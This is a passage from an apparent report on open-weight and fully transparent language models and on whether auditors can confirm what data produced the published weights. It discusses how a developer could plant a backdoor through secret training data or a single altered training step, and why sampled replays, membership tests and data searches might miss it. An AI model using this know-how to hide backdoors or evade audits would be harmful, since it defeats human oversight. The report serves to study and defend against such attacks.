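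The examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests have a similar origin. The mixture has 13,765 of them, fewer than four in every thousand, and they came from an NVIDIA dataset. The Apertus team found that the original answers refused too many harmless requests and sometimes helped with dangerous ones, so it had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B-Safeguard write new answers and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B check them.

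This is a sensible repair, and auditors can read all the new answers. But they cannot find out why OpenAI's model treats one request as dangerous and a similar one as harmless, because OpenAI has not published what that model was trained on. The answers are the part of the training data that matters most for safety, and their origin is among the hardest to examine. If the model has a blind spot, the answers may reproduce it, and the dataset may lack the examples that would reveal it.

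The other model's influence is sometimes visible. In one multilingual dataset, Xu and colleagues found answers in which the assistant used the name of a different model, EuroLLM, and had those answers rewritten. A model trained on another model's text can also pick up traits that no reader would notice in that text.

Zingg and colleagues report that in the later alignment stage, a language model also scored some of the answers against the Swiss AI Charter, the project's published statement of principles. The charter is helpful because most developers leave outsiders to guess which behaviour they were aiming for. An auditor can read the principles and the answers, but a model again judged how well they matched.

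### How openness is scored

Several organisations score the openness of models, and their results differ because they count different things. The European Open Source AI Index covers about 120 models, and its checks include six kinds of documentation. YuLan, a Chinese university model, ranks first, followed by Apertus 1.0, BLOOMZ (a fine-tuned version of BLOOM), Olmo 3 and SmolLM3.

The index's standard for data disclosure is lenient. Blankvoort distinguishes four things a developer can disclose: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method, and the full dataset. The index counts any one of them as satisfactory disclosure, so a model released with only a list of sources can receive the same mark as one released with its full dataset. A list of sources helps an author who wants to know whether a model was trained on her books, but an auditor looking for planted examples needs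 the full dataset.

Good documentation can also make up for unreleased data in the ranking. Microsoft's Phi-4 ranks one place above Apple's OpenELM, although Zingg and colleagues class the Phi family as closed in data and procedure and OpenELM as fully transparent. The index also covers only some of the field, and in August 2026 it had no entry for Marin or Nemotron 3.

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "completeness", which is how much of a model's development a developer releases, from "openness", which is whether the licences allow free use. A model can have one without the other, for example if the developer publishes all the data but forbids others to reuse it. The framework sorts models into ranked classes, and the highest follows the ideals of open science, with data, code and papers all available. For a safety audit, completeness matters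 more, as long as the licence lets an auditor read the material and report on it.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the weights and code, but not the training data. They must describe the data in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Data that a developer is not allowed to share can stay private if the description covers it. Zingg and colleagues consider this insufficient for open data. It also limits auditors, who cannot search the data for a backdoor if they have only a description of it.

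Few popular models meet even the OSI's standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviews 16 notable releases with downloadable weights and finds that none includes the account of its data the OSI asks for. Elsewhere in the report, Mozilla praises the Swiss project for releasing its weights, data and code.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies rather than models, using 100 questions on topics such as data, computing power, risks and use. The average score was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 a year earlier, though the researchers had also changed many of the questions. IBM came first with 95, but its Granite models are in the lower half of the European index. A company can score highly on the Stanford index by explaining what it did, while the European index gives more credit for releasing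 the materials.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the forms that European law requires. Its *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the Apertus form 54% for transparency, a C, and 61% for usefulness, a C+. According to the lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, the transparency grade measures how a developer presents the information, and the usefulness grade measures whether the information meets the needs of those who use it.

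The low grades come mainly from one section. The Institute ticked "yes" when asked whether it had used crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, and gave no details. That section scored 2% for transparency and zero for usefulness, while the section on public datasets scored 100% for both. Xu and colleagues mention that downloading images from a long list of addresses produces traffic much like a crawler's, which may explain the tick. The form also has only a ticked box for synthetic data, yet the lab gave that section full marks for transparency. The technical report lists the models that wrote the data.

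### The legal cost of disclosure

Publishing training data makes a developer easier to sue. An author who suspects that a company used her book can search public data for the title, but if the data is secret, she has to find other evidence. Zingg and colleagues describe open data as indisputable proof of use and note that the legal rules on such use remain unsettled.

Authors have already used developers' disclosures in lawsuits. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, filed in 2023, they cited Meta's own paper on the first Llama model, which listed Books3, a collection of pirated books within the Pile. In 2025 the writers Grady Hendrix and Jennifer Roberson sued Apple over OpenELM. Apple had named RedPajama as one of the model's sources, and RedPajama had included Books3. In June 2025 the judge in the Meta case ruled, on the evidence before him, that training on the authors' books was fair use. But a developer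 has to pay for its defence even if it wins, and one that had published nothing about its data might have avoided the suit.

Zingg and colleagues conclude that legal uncertainty has already led to a decline in open training data. They cite earlier studies as evidence of the decline and see Nemotron 3's partial release as an example of the resulting caution. The share of the decline due to lawsuits is hard to determine, because companies also keep data secret from competitors. The large releases of 2026 show that some developers still accept the legal risk. Universities and public institutions developed K2 Horizon and Apertus, and they may weigh commercial secrecy differently from a company that sells access to its models.

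Developers can lower the risk by using less data. Honouring website owners' opt-outs removed 8% of the English data and 4% of the non-English data from Apertus's training set, according to Schlag (2026), one of the project's leaders. The team also uses the Goldfish loss, which skips predicting some tokens during training so that the model is less able to memorise long passages. Zingg and colleagues caution that this reduces verbatim copying but does not eliminate it.

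The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). By early August 2026, when enforcement began, researchers had found 39 such summaries and believed that 20 more were missing (AI Accountability Lab, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency*, from Tech Policy Press, judged that developers of open-source models were ahead of the others. The summaries help authors learn whose work a model has used, but they contain no training data, so they add little for an auditor who wants to search the data.

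### How far these models trail the strongest ones

The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Mozilla reproduces the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a range of tests into one score. On 1 September 2026, closed models held the first four places and open-weight models the next four, and the best closed model led the best open-weight model by about three points. On a similar index from the research group Epoch AI, the gap was five points, compared with an average of eight points, or about four months of progress.

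Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully transparent models still trail open-weight ones. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports, based on the project's own figures, that the original 70-billion-parameter Apertus is well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that it was about two years behind the best American models at release. Version 1.5 has narrowed the gap, but Liip, a Zurich digital agency that tested it, has not yet used it in client work.

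Other developers report smaller differences. Ai2 found that its largest Olmo 3 reasoning model came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size, after training on about one-sixth as many tokens. Xing told Reuters that K2 Horizon shows a model can be open and still perform competitively. Both developers were assessing their own models, and Qwen 3 was not among the strongest models even in 2025.

Openness accounts for only part of the gap. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for Asian languages, told Swissinfo that a fully open developer has to do without some data, which affects performance. But money and computing power matter too. The Apertus team trained the larger version 1.5 model on half the planned number of tokens because it wanted the computers for its next project.

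The gap limits what a certifier can learn from these models. If an auditor finds that Apertus gives no useful help with making a weapon, its refusal training may have worked, or the model may know too little chemistry. A stronger model trained on the same refusal data could behave differently. A method of searching data that works with a 32-billion-weight model would also need retesting on a much larger one. K2 Horizon's largest model, with 375 billion weights, gives researchers a better chance to run such tests than they had before.

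### Audits and certificates

The outside assessments described above all concern openness or documentation. The European index records what developers have released, and the AI Accountability Lab grades how well they have filled in a form. None is an independent safety audit, and none has produced a safety certificate for Apertus or any other model in the table. An A from the lab does not indicate whether a model gives dangerous advice.

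The Apertus project ran its own safety tests. Xu and colleagues report results from standard safety benchmarks and from manual tests before release, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, sexual abuse and harmful health advice. An auditor could build on this work and, because the weights are public, repeat it without asking permission.

An earlier version of the project's website, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, also made a broader claim, advertising the model as "Compliant at Scale" and built to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The current version, *Open weights, open data, open science*, has the heading "Responsible at Scale" and drops the reference to the Act. In its form, the Swiss National AI Institute answers "no" when asked whether it has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Signing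 would be a commitment by the developer and would not certify the model.

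## Whether the published data produced the published weights

Even a complete and well-documented text collection may not be what produced the weights published with it. The Apertus 1.5 team noticed the error in their failed first run because the model got worse, but they could have missed a milder one. A dishonest developer could also secretly train on extra documents.

Auditors can already make some simple checks, such as comparing the hashes of the weights and datasets, reading the code, and retraining part of the model to see whether the result is roughly the same, as Zingg and colleagues describe. But a matching hash shows only that the auditor has the published file, not how the developer made it, so users of a fully transparent model still have to take the developer's word on this point.

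Programmers solve this problem with reproducible builds. Ai2 and Marin also promise reproducibility, but *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that the promise is weaker for a language model. Someone with enough computing power could follow the published recipe for Olmo, Apertus, Marin or Pythia and get a similar model. Its weights would differ slightly from the published ones, so comparing them could neither confirm nor refute the developer's account.

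### Why retraining does not settle it

The first obstacle is the computing time that retraining takes. Donaghy and colleagues work for Gensyn, which built a small model called Open-1B to show how outsiders could check a training run. They measured the speed of ordinary training on the 48 chips used for Open-1B, and at that speed the model's 400 billion training tokens would take about four days. Apertus 1.0 has roughly 44 times as many weights, and its training text was about 37 times as long, so retraining it on those chips would take something like 18 years. Zingg and colleagues note that very few organisations could retrain a large model, and that matching the original hardware exactly is difficult.

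The second obstacle would remain even if computing were free. Computers store most fractions only approximately and round the result of almost every operation, so the order of a sum affects its result. In double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.30000000000000004 + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6

The two answers differ in the sixteenth digit. Training a model involves an enormous number of such sums. An ordinary processor may add the numbers from first to last, but a graphics processor (GPU), the chip most developers use for training, splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the partial results in a pattern that depends on the hardware. Training also uses much less precise numbers than the example. Open-1B's weights are in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

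Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences, such as those from rounding, carry forward and can grow. After thousands of steps, an auditor who has honestly retrained a model will have different weights from the developer's. The auditor can't tell whether rounding or an undisclosed training document caused the difference.

Most machine-learning software has a "deterministic" setting, but a deterministic computation can still give different results on different hardware. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from bitwise reproducibility, which people often confuse with it. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives exactly the same result on different hardware, such as an ordinary processor and a GPU. According to Gensyn's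 documentation, the deterministic mode in PyTorch, the most common software for training models, provides only the first property. Two generations of NVIDIA chips, the A100 and the H100, will still produce different outputs. A developer can use this mode to repeat its own run, but an outside auditor with other machines cannot rely on it.

### Checking a run in pieces

An auditor could avoid retraining the whole model by checking samples of the run and tolerating small differences. In proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves checkpoints during training, along with the settings and a record of which examples went into each batch. The auditor chooses some stretches between neighbouring checkpoints, retrains them, and measures how far each result is from the developer's later checkpoint. A stretch passes if the distance is below a set tolerance.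 The developer mainly needs extra storage, while the auditor needs only enough compute to repeat the chosen stretches.

The tolerance is also the method's weak point. It has to be wide enough to allow for ordinary differences between machines, so a forger could train on slightly different data whose effect stays within it, or construct a chain of false checkpoints close enough together to pass. Zingg and colleagues conclude that proof-of-learning is not robust enough to give sufficient guarantees.

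Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud designed proof-of-training-data to check which texts a developer used. The developer hands over the code, the checkpoints and the training data in its claimed order. The verifier can retrain some segments of the run, and can also use the fact that a model tends to predict text it has just processed better than similar text it has not yet reached. If the developer claims that a batch of articles came just before a checkpoint, the model saved at that checkpoint should predict those articles unusually well. This second check takes little compute because it requires no retraining.

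A developer who listed a large dataset without using it would probably fail such a test, but a few additional documents would hardly change the averages. Donaghy and colleagues argue that both methods give only probabilistic assurance and could miss a backdoor, since a few examples can be enough to create one. They are promoting a rival method, but their objection follows from how the two methods work.

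### Cryptographic proofs, referees and secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need for a tolerance. It convinces a verifier that someone carried out a specified computation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. The developer would first publish a commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of the training dataset without disclosing them, and then prove that this dataset and a given program produced the published weights. The verifier would have little work to do, but Zingg and colleagues consider such proofs impractical because they require too much computation from the developer.

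Recent work on a simpler task suggests how much computing it would take to prove that the published data produced the published weights. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with several partners, proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that, for a model with 400 billion weights, this takes about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally, measured per GPU. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. At that rate, a single chip would need more than 4,000 years to process 15 trillion tokens, the amount of text in the first Apertus training run. Training also takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as running a model. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to prepare a commitment to the weights, which it then reuses for about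 16 million requests, whereas in training the weights change at every step.

Even a proof that needed little compute would depend on the software that makes and checks it. FlashProve exists as a research paper, a formally verified protocol and a working program. Anthropic does not promise that the three match, according to Help Net Security, so someone has to compare them by hand.

Gensyn's *Verde* describes a protocol for checking machine-learning work done by suppliers who may be dishonest. It lets a referee settle disputes without repeating the whole training run. Two or more parties carry out the same run and record a hash after each step. If their final results differ, the referee compares the hashes from the halfway point. If those match, the runs diverged in the second half, and otherwise in the first. By repeatedly halving the range, the referee can find the first disputed step among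 80,000 in about 17 comparisons. The referee then narrows the dispute to one operation within that step and recomputes only that operation to determine who was wrong.

The referee does very little computing, but at least two parties have to pay for the whole training run, and one of them must be honest. If they collude, or if only the developer can pay for it, no dispute reaches the referee. The method also requires bitwise reproducible arithmetic, because otherwise two honest parties with different chips would disagree at the first step.

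Secure hardware can provide a signed record of how a model was trained, so an auditor doesn't have to repeat the training. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to alter. The processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the program also records the hashes of the data and the final weights, an auditor can check the signature and learn which data and code produced the model. The auditor must then trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer, and trust that nobody has broken into the protected area. Zingg and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated this only for small models and for fine-tuning, mainly because of hardware limits.

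Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware also work with secret data. If they became affordable, the developer of a closed model could prove which dataset produced its weights without publishing any of the data, although outsiders still could not search it. Publication is therefore not the only possible way to establish the second premise. Both methods must be in place before training begins, so a developer cannot use them to prove what an existing model was trained on.

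### Testing for individual documents

Auditors can also use a membership test to look for signs in the finished model that a particular document was in its training set. The test relies on models' tendency to predict text they were trained on better than other text. Auditors can run it without access to the weights if they can see the probability of each token.

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, set out a careful version. They split a document into chunks and compute several measures for each. One is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss L per token, so that a low value means the model predicted the chunk well. Another looks only at the tokens the model found hardest to predict. The method combines these measures into one score per document, giving extra weight to a few very suspicious passages,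 because a model may have memorised only parts of a long book. It then compares the document with n others that the auditor knows the developer did not use:

p = (1 + number of unused documents with an equal or higher score) / (n + 1)

If the document scores higher than all 99 unused documents, the p-value is 0.01. This result is valid only if the unused documents resemble the one being tested. If they come from a different period or cover a different subject, the model might predict them less accurately for that reason alone.

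Niu and colleagues needed models with known training data, such as the openly released Pythia. They tested Pythia on scientific papers from the Pile because the Pile's publishers had divided it into training and held-out parts. Publishing data thus helps researchers develop tests for models whose data is secret.

For the second premise, these tests can provide evidence against a developer's account but cannot confirm it. If a model shows strong signs of having learned from a collection of books that the developer did not list, the record is probably incomplete. A lack of such signs is much weaker evidence that the record is complete. The tests assume that the developer did not use a document and look for evidence that it did, so they can miss a document that had too little effect on the model to detect.

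The auditor also has to supply the text to be tested. To show that the developer used nothing beyond the published collection, the auditor would have to test every other text the developer might have had, including texts nobody else has seen, such as a planted example with an invented trigger phrase. Testing many texts also produces false positives. At a threshold of 1%, a test of a million unlisted web pages would flag about 10,000 of them even if the developer had used none. Niu and colleagues use a standard correction that limits the expected share of false accusations among the flagged documents, to 10% in their experiments. The correction also makes it harder to flag a single document with moderate evidence against it.

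Finally, the method needs a small set of documents whose status is known, to learn how to combine its measures. Niu and colleagues suggest an auditor might get these from the developer. That is reasonable in a copyright dispute where both sides cooperate, but an auditor who suspects the developer of hiding data should not depend on the developer's labels.

### How Open-1B makes each step repeatable

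Gensyn planned for verification from the start with Open-1B, which it released in September 2026. The model has 1.61 billion weights, and its training text comes from four public collections of web pages, code and mathematics. Gensyn published the dataset, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a tool for auditing the run. Anyone can use the tool to repeat a training step on an NVIDIA chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, and should get the same bits the original cluster produced.

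The first requirement is identical arithmetic. Gensyn wrote a library called RepOps that performs every sum in one fixed order on all supported hardware. It also removes some less obvious differences:

- Some chips compute a × b + c in a single operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. RepOps always rounds twice.
- Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero. Other chips normally keep them, so RepOps makes those chips discard them too.
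- Each type of chip has its own way of producing random numbers from a seed. RepOps calculates each random number from the seed and its position in the sequence, so the chip makes no difference.
- NVIDIA's software divides by multiplying by a reciprocal, which can change the last bit. Gensyn's program does the same everywhere when it averages gradients.

The auditor's machine must also receive the same text in the same order. With ordinary training software, the batches change when the number of chips changes. Gensyn instead defined a single stream of text that depends only on the seed (42) and the lists of files. Three random generators determine which source supplies the next document, the order of the files within each source, and the order of the documents within each file. The program joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens before dividing the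 windows among the chips.

The last requirement concerns communication between the 48 chips. Each chip computes a gradient for its share of the batch, and the cluster adds these gradients together. In standard software, the order of addition depends on the cluster's layout, which a lone computer cannot imitate. Gensyn replaced it with a fixed pattern in which the eight chips within each server add their results in ascending order, and the servers then combine their totals in pairs.

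During an audit, one device does the work of every chip in turn. It computes the first chip's gradient, then the second's, and adds them in the order the cluster used, keeping only a few partial sums in memory. After updating the weights, it computes a hash and compares it with the one Gensyn published for that step. The hash covers the batch, the weights, the gradients and the running averages that the program uses to set the size of each update, so changing a single document would alter it.

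Engineering problems interrupted the original run several times, so Gensyn completed it in seven segments, restarting from an earlier checkpoint each time. The team checked the restarts by comparing the hashes of steps it had run twice. This confirmed that the cluster could repeat its own work, which is easier than getting the same bits from a different type of machine.

### What reproducibility costs

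Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with a well-optimised PyTorch version of the same model, in short trials of 30 steps. The table shows the speeds on all six servers.

| Software | Tokens per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit arithmetic | 1,136,000 | – |
| Reproducible, 16-bit | 129,100 | 8.8 times |
| Reproducible, 8-bit | 217,500 | 5.2 times |
| Reproducible, 8-bit, with a hash at every step | 169,400 | 6.7 times |

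Gensyn's headline figure is that reproducibility makes training about five times slower. This excludes the time taken to compute hashes, even though the released run computed them and an auditor would need them for comparison. Each hash takes about six seconds because the program first copies the data from the GPU to the CPU. Gensyn expects to remove nearly all of this delay by computing the hashes on the GPU.

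The comparison also depends on the network. Gensyn's servers had a slow connection, which held back PyTorch more than the reproducible version. Under those conditions, PyTorch used 27% of the chips' theoretical capacity and the reproducible version used about 5%. On a single server, where the connection hardly matters, PyTorch was 6.8 times faster even without hashing. A developer with a fast network would probably see a slowdown closer to that figure until the software improves.

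Gensyn trained Open-1B for 27.8 days on 48 H100s, which was enough for only a tenth as many tokens as Ai2 used for OLMo 2 1B, an earlier Olmo model of similar size. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on ten standard tests, compared with 31.9 for the Ai2 model after its main pretraining stage. It scored higher on two of the tests, one with school science questions and one with harder questions from many subjects, but much lower on factual knowledge.

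The lower scores are due partly to less training text and partly to the 8-bit numbers that Gensyn used for much of the arithmetic to gain speed. When the team trained the same design on the same data with PyTorch in 16-bit arithmetic, the loss L was about 0.2 lower by the end. The 16-bit reproducible version would have avoided some of this extra loss, but it was 1.7 times slower again.

A slowdown of five to seven times is manageable for a model of this size, but it could prevent a developer whose training run already occupies thousands of chips for months from releasing a competitive model. Zingg and colleagues consider verifiable training effective for models with around 1 billion weights but not yet efficient enough for the largest ones. They add that the verifier needs a lot of computing power.

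### Dividing the audit

One person with one H100 would need more than two years to replay the whole Open-1B run, judging by the speed of a single server. Gensyn proposes to split the 80,957 steps among many independent auditors, who would each certify some of them and together cover the run.

How much this proves depends on how many steps they cover. Suppose a dishonest developer altered one step, and auditors replay a random 1% of the run, or about 810 steps. They have a 1% chance of including the altered step, so the developer escapes 99 times in 100. In general, if the developer altered k steps and auditors replay a fraction f of the run, the chance that they catch at least one is approximately:

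P(caught) ≈ 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

| Altered steps | 1% replayed | 10% replayed | 50% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Auditors who replay a random sample of training steps are likely to catch a developer who cheated throughout the run. To have a 95% chance of catching a single altered step, however, they would have to replay 95% of the run.

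A single training step could be enough to insert a backdoor. Each step in the main part of the run covers about 4.7 million tokens, or some 3,500 documents of average length, and a backdoor may need far fewer. The developer could also depart from the training procedure by stopping the run, secretly training the model on other data, and continuing from the new weights. Every later step would replay perfectly. Only the step at which the weights changed would fail, so auditors who skipped that step would find nothing wrong. They could look for sudden jumps between the published checkpoints, but a developer could keep the change small.

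Auditors can replay every step of training for a model of this size. They don't have to work from beginning to end, because they can start from any published checkpoint. The run divides into about 810 blocks of 100 steps, and one H100 should be able to replay a block in roughly a day. A certifying body that could rent a cluster like Gensyn's would need about a month for the whole run and would not have to rely on volunteers. If it did use volunteers, it would need to know which steps each had replayed and have some reason to believe their reports, since someone who replayed nothing could still claim a match.

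Gensyn's whole training run results in one hash, which commits Gensyn to one exact account of the run. Auditors establish that the account is true by replaying all of it, including generating the starting weights from the seed. Donaghy and colleagues write that the hash "definitively proves" that Gensyn trained the model as declared, but the hash does not prove this without the replay.

### What auditors would still have to trust

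Gensyn measured all these figures itself and has a commercial interest in the result. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes a business built around a digital token and an online market in which AI models settle bets about real events. Gensyn presents reproducible computation as the reason to trust those settlements, and the filing lists building "auditable AI models" among the company's activities. An independent group can check the central claim by replaying steps on its own hardware, so readers depend less on Gensyn's word for that claim than for the speed comparisons.

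The software is a harder problem. Donaghy and colleagues publish the training code and the audit tool, but they describe RepOps, the library that does the arithmetic, as proprietary. Gensyn also markets a separate product for running finished models with reproducible results, and warns in its documentation that the product is not entirely open source. In its licence notes, Gensyn lists the reproducible operations as a binary, a file that computers can run but people cannot easily read. If auditors of Open-1B have to use RepOps in the same form, they can confirm that it gives the same answer twice but cannot see what it computes. A fault or hidden change in the library would affect both the original run and the replay, so the hashes would still match.

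Another group could remedy this weakness by writing its own version of the library from the fixed rules for ordering and rounding that the results depend on. If the two versions produced the same hashes, auditors would no longer have to trust Gensyn's code. A certifier would also have to preserve the exact version of the software. According to Gensyn's documentation, an update to its product for running models changed the last bits of one operation, after which some older results no longer passed verification.

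Open-1B is also a base model, so the method has yet to cover the post-training stages that matter most for many safety claims. Supervised fine-tuning should be straightforward to add, because it uses the same kind of calculation on different text. Reinforcement learning is harder, because the model writes its own answers during training and an auditor would have to reproduce every answer and its score. If the model uses outside tools such as a search engine, the developer must also record exactly what those tools returned. Gensyn's documentation already includes this warning for running finished models, and long training runs with tools would require far more of these records.

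Gensyn took its four text collections from other publishers and relied on their filtering, adding only a few simple filters of its own. Replaying the run shows that these texts produced the weights, but not how the original publishers chose them. The replay also doesn't cover the attempts that Gensyn abandoned. In one earlier run, a fault in the 8-bit arithmetic made the gradients grow steadily after about 116 billion tokens, and the team changed the design before starting the run it released.

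Within these limits, a complete replay would be valuable to a certifier because it would rule out undisclosed pretraining data, including secret documents that a developer had used to plant a backdoor. An auditor would then be certain only of which texts went in, although Donaghy and colleagues say the auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". If one of the 332 million documents in Open-1B's collection carries a hidden trigger, replaying the step that used it will still reproduce the published hash exactly.

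## What inspection of training data can find

Auditors who know which texts a model was trained on still have to find out what those texts contain. Dolma 3, the collection from which Ai2 drew the pretraining text for Olmo 3, holds 9.31 trillion tokens in 9.97 billion documents. One person reading 330 tokens (about 250 words) a minute without stopping would need about 54,000 years to read it all, and ten thousand people working ordinary office hours would need more than 23 years.

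The model was trained on a selection of 5.93 trillion tokens, which would take one person 34,000 years to read. The published version of this selection is a reconstruction that includes every document that contributed at least one token, so it may contain passages the model was not trained on. At this scale, inspection means searching for particular text, reading a random sample, or running a program that sorts the documents.

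### Searching, sampling and classifying

A search engine for training data needs an index, because scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take too long. Infini-gram, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the collection sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, and the program finds them by repeatedly halving the search range. About 43 halvings are enough for a collection the size of Dolma 3. The search returns how often the phrase occurs and where.

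WIMBD, short for *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar and colleagues, 2023), can both search a collection and count what is in it, for example by listing the most common websites or phrases. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on an earlier Ai2 collection, used it to show that Google's patent site supplied more tokens than any other, followed by the sites of two scientific publishers, Nature and Frontiers. Such counts can reveal a skewed or badly filtered collection. But an exact search finds only what someone thought to look for, and it misses other spellings.

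Auditors can sample documents at random without first suspecting a particular problem. This works well for common problems but very badly for rare ones. If 2% of a collection is spam, a reader will see about 20 examples in the first thousand documents. If a collection of 10 billion documents contains 250 bad ones, auditors would have to sample about 120 million documents for a 95% chance of drawing even one. At the average length of a document in Dolma 3, one person would need about 650 years to read that sample without stopping, and would still have to recognise the bad document.

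A classifier is a program that has learned from examples to sort documents into categories. Ai2 used one to divide its web pages into 24 topics, including adult content, and another to score their quality. Both had to be fast enough to process billions of pages, so Ai2 trained a simple topic classifier to imitate a larger, slower one.

Ai2 used more capable models to look for personal data in its collection of academic PDFs. Google's Gemma 3 12B checked the first page of each document for sensitive details such as government identity numbers, and a smaller Gemma model classified each document by type from its first 5,000 characters. The type matters because a name and an employer are normal on a conference paper but not on a bank statement. Human annotators helped identify which kinds of document people mean to publish, and Ai2 based its rules on this. The process removed 4.9% of the documents,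 leaving 148 million. Neither check covered the whole of a long document, so a medical record in an appendix could have passed both.

An auditor can repeat this work with other tools because the data is public, but the published pool contains only what was left after cleaning. Ai2 cut 252.6 billion web documents to 9.7 billion, mostly by applying simple rules and removing duplicates. To check whether the filters wrongly removed anything, an auditor has to go back to the original web archive.

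### What a match proves

OlmoTrace, an Ai2 tool that runs on infini-gram, shows training documents next to a model's answer. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training text, drops those made up of common words, and ranks the documents containing the rest by similarity to the conversation.

Suppose a model gives the wrong date for a battle, and OlmoTrace finds the same sentence in a forum post. The match proves that the post is in the collection and, if the developer's record is accurate, that the model trained on it. But the model may have learned the date from other documents that word it differently, which an exact search would miss. Even an answer with no match may depend heavily on a text that it paraphrases.

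The OlmoTrace paper cautions against treating the retrieved documents as the cause of an answer. Ai2 made a stronger claim when it released Olmo 3, advertising "full traceability back to training data."

Timing can strengthen the evidence. According to *OLMo* (2024), the first model in the series was released with more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, and tools for looking up which data the model was trained on at each step. An auditor could find the step that used the forum post, then test the checkpoints saved just before and after it. If only the later one gives the wrong date, the post is more likely to be the source of the error, although the model was trained on thousands of other documents in the same interval.

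The most convincing test is to train the model twice, with and without the suspect text, and compare the results. This is too expensive to do for every document, but developers can do it for whole groups of documents, especially in the shorter stages late in training.

### What searches have found

The best-known discovery concerns LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion links to captioned images, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the collection contained child sexual abuse material. Researchers cannot lawfully download and view such images, so the Observatory used the safety scores that LAION had published with its links to select likely cases, then had them checked against digital fingerprints of known abuse images. It found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations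 confirmed about 1,000 of them.

The true number was probably higher, since many links had stopped working and fingerprints identify only known images. LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and the Observatory.

The Observatory could do this because LAION had published both the links and the scores. A company with a secret dataset might have had the same problem, and no outsider could have checked. But LAION-5B had been public for more than a year and a half by then, and the cleaned version did not change the models that developers had already trained.

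In a 2025 audit, Rachel Hong and colleagues examined about 0.1% of DataComp CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion images with captions. They found credit cards, passports and other identity documents, as well as more than 800 job application documents that they could link to real people. From this sample they estimated that the whole set contains hundreds of millions of images with personal information. The curators had used a program to blur faces, but it had missed many.

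This audit also depended on public data, but the remedy was weaker. People can ask for their own images to be removed, which helps only those who know their images are in the collection. Users had already downloaded CommonPool about two million times, and nobody can recall those copies.

Also in 2025, the company Truffle Security searched for passwords and access keys in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that supplies much of the text for language models. It scanned 2.67 billion pages from the December 2024 snapshot for strings that looked like keys, tested each one, and found 11,908 that still worked. Website developers had left them in the code of public pages, often repeating the same key on many pages. Truffle Security contacted the companies whose customers were most affected and helped them cancel several thousand keys. Ai2 took Olmo 3's web text from 104 Common Crawl snapshots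 reaching to the end of 2024, so that text may include some of the same keys, although Ai2's filters may have removed many of the pages.

Zingg and colleagues point out that anyone can search open training data for sensitive information, so a thief could also use it to find access keys that still work.

In two of these cases, the searchers could reliably confirm each suspicion by checking a fingerprint against known images or testing whether a key worked. For CommonPool, people could recognise a passport by looking at the picture. Inspection of training data has been most successful with material like this, which has a known form and is easy to verify once found. Auditors cannot count on either advantage when they look for a text that someone has deliberately disguised.

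### Leaked test questions

Auditors also search training data for the questions used to test models. If a model was trained on a test's questions and answers, its score may reflect memory instead of ability. The same problem would undermine a safety certificate based on published test prompts, because a model could learn to refuse those prompts and still comply with others.

Outsiders can search public training data for leaked test questions, whereas with a closed model they can look for indirect signs of leaks or rely on what the developer reports. *Dolma* reports that such a search of the first Dolma collection found over 90% of the questions from several standard tests, including HumanEval, a widely used programming test.

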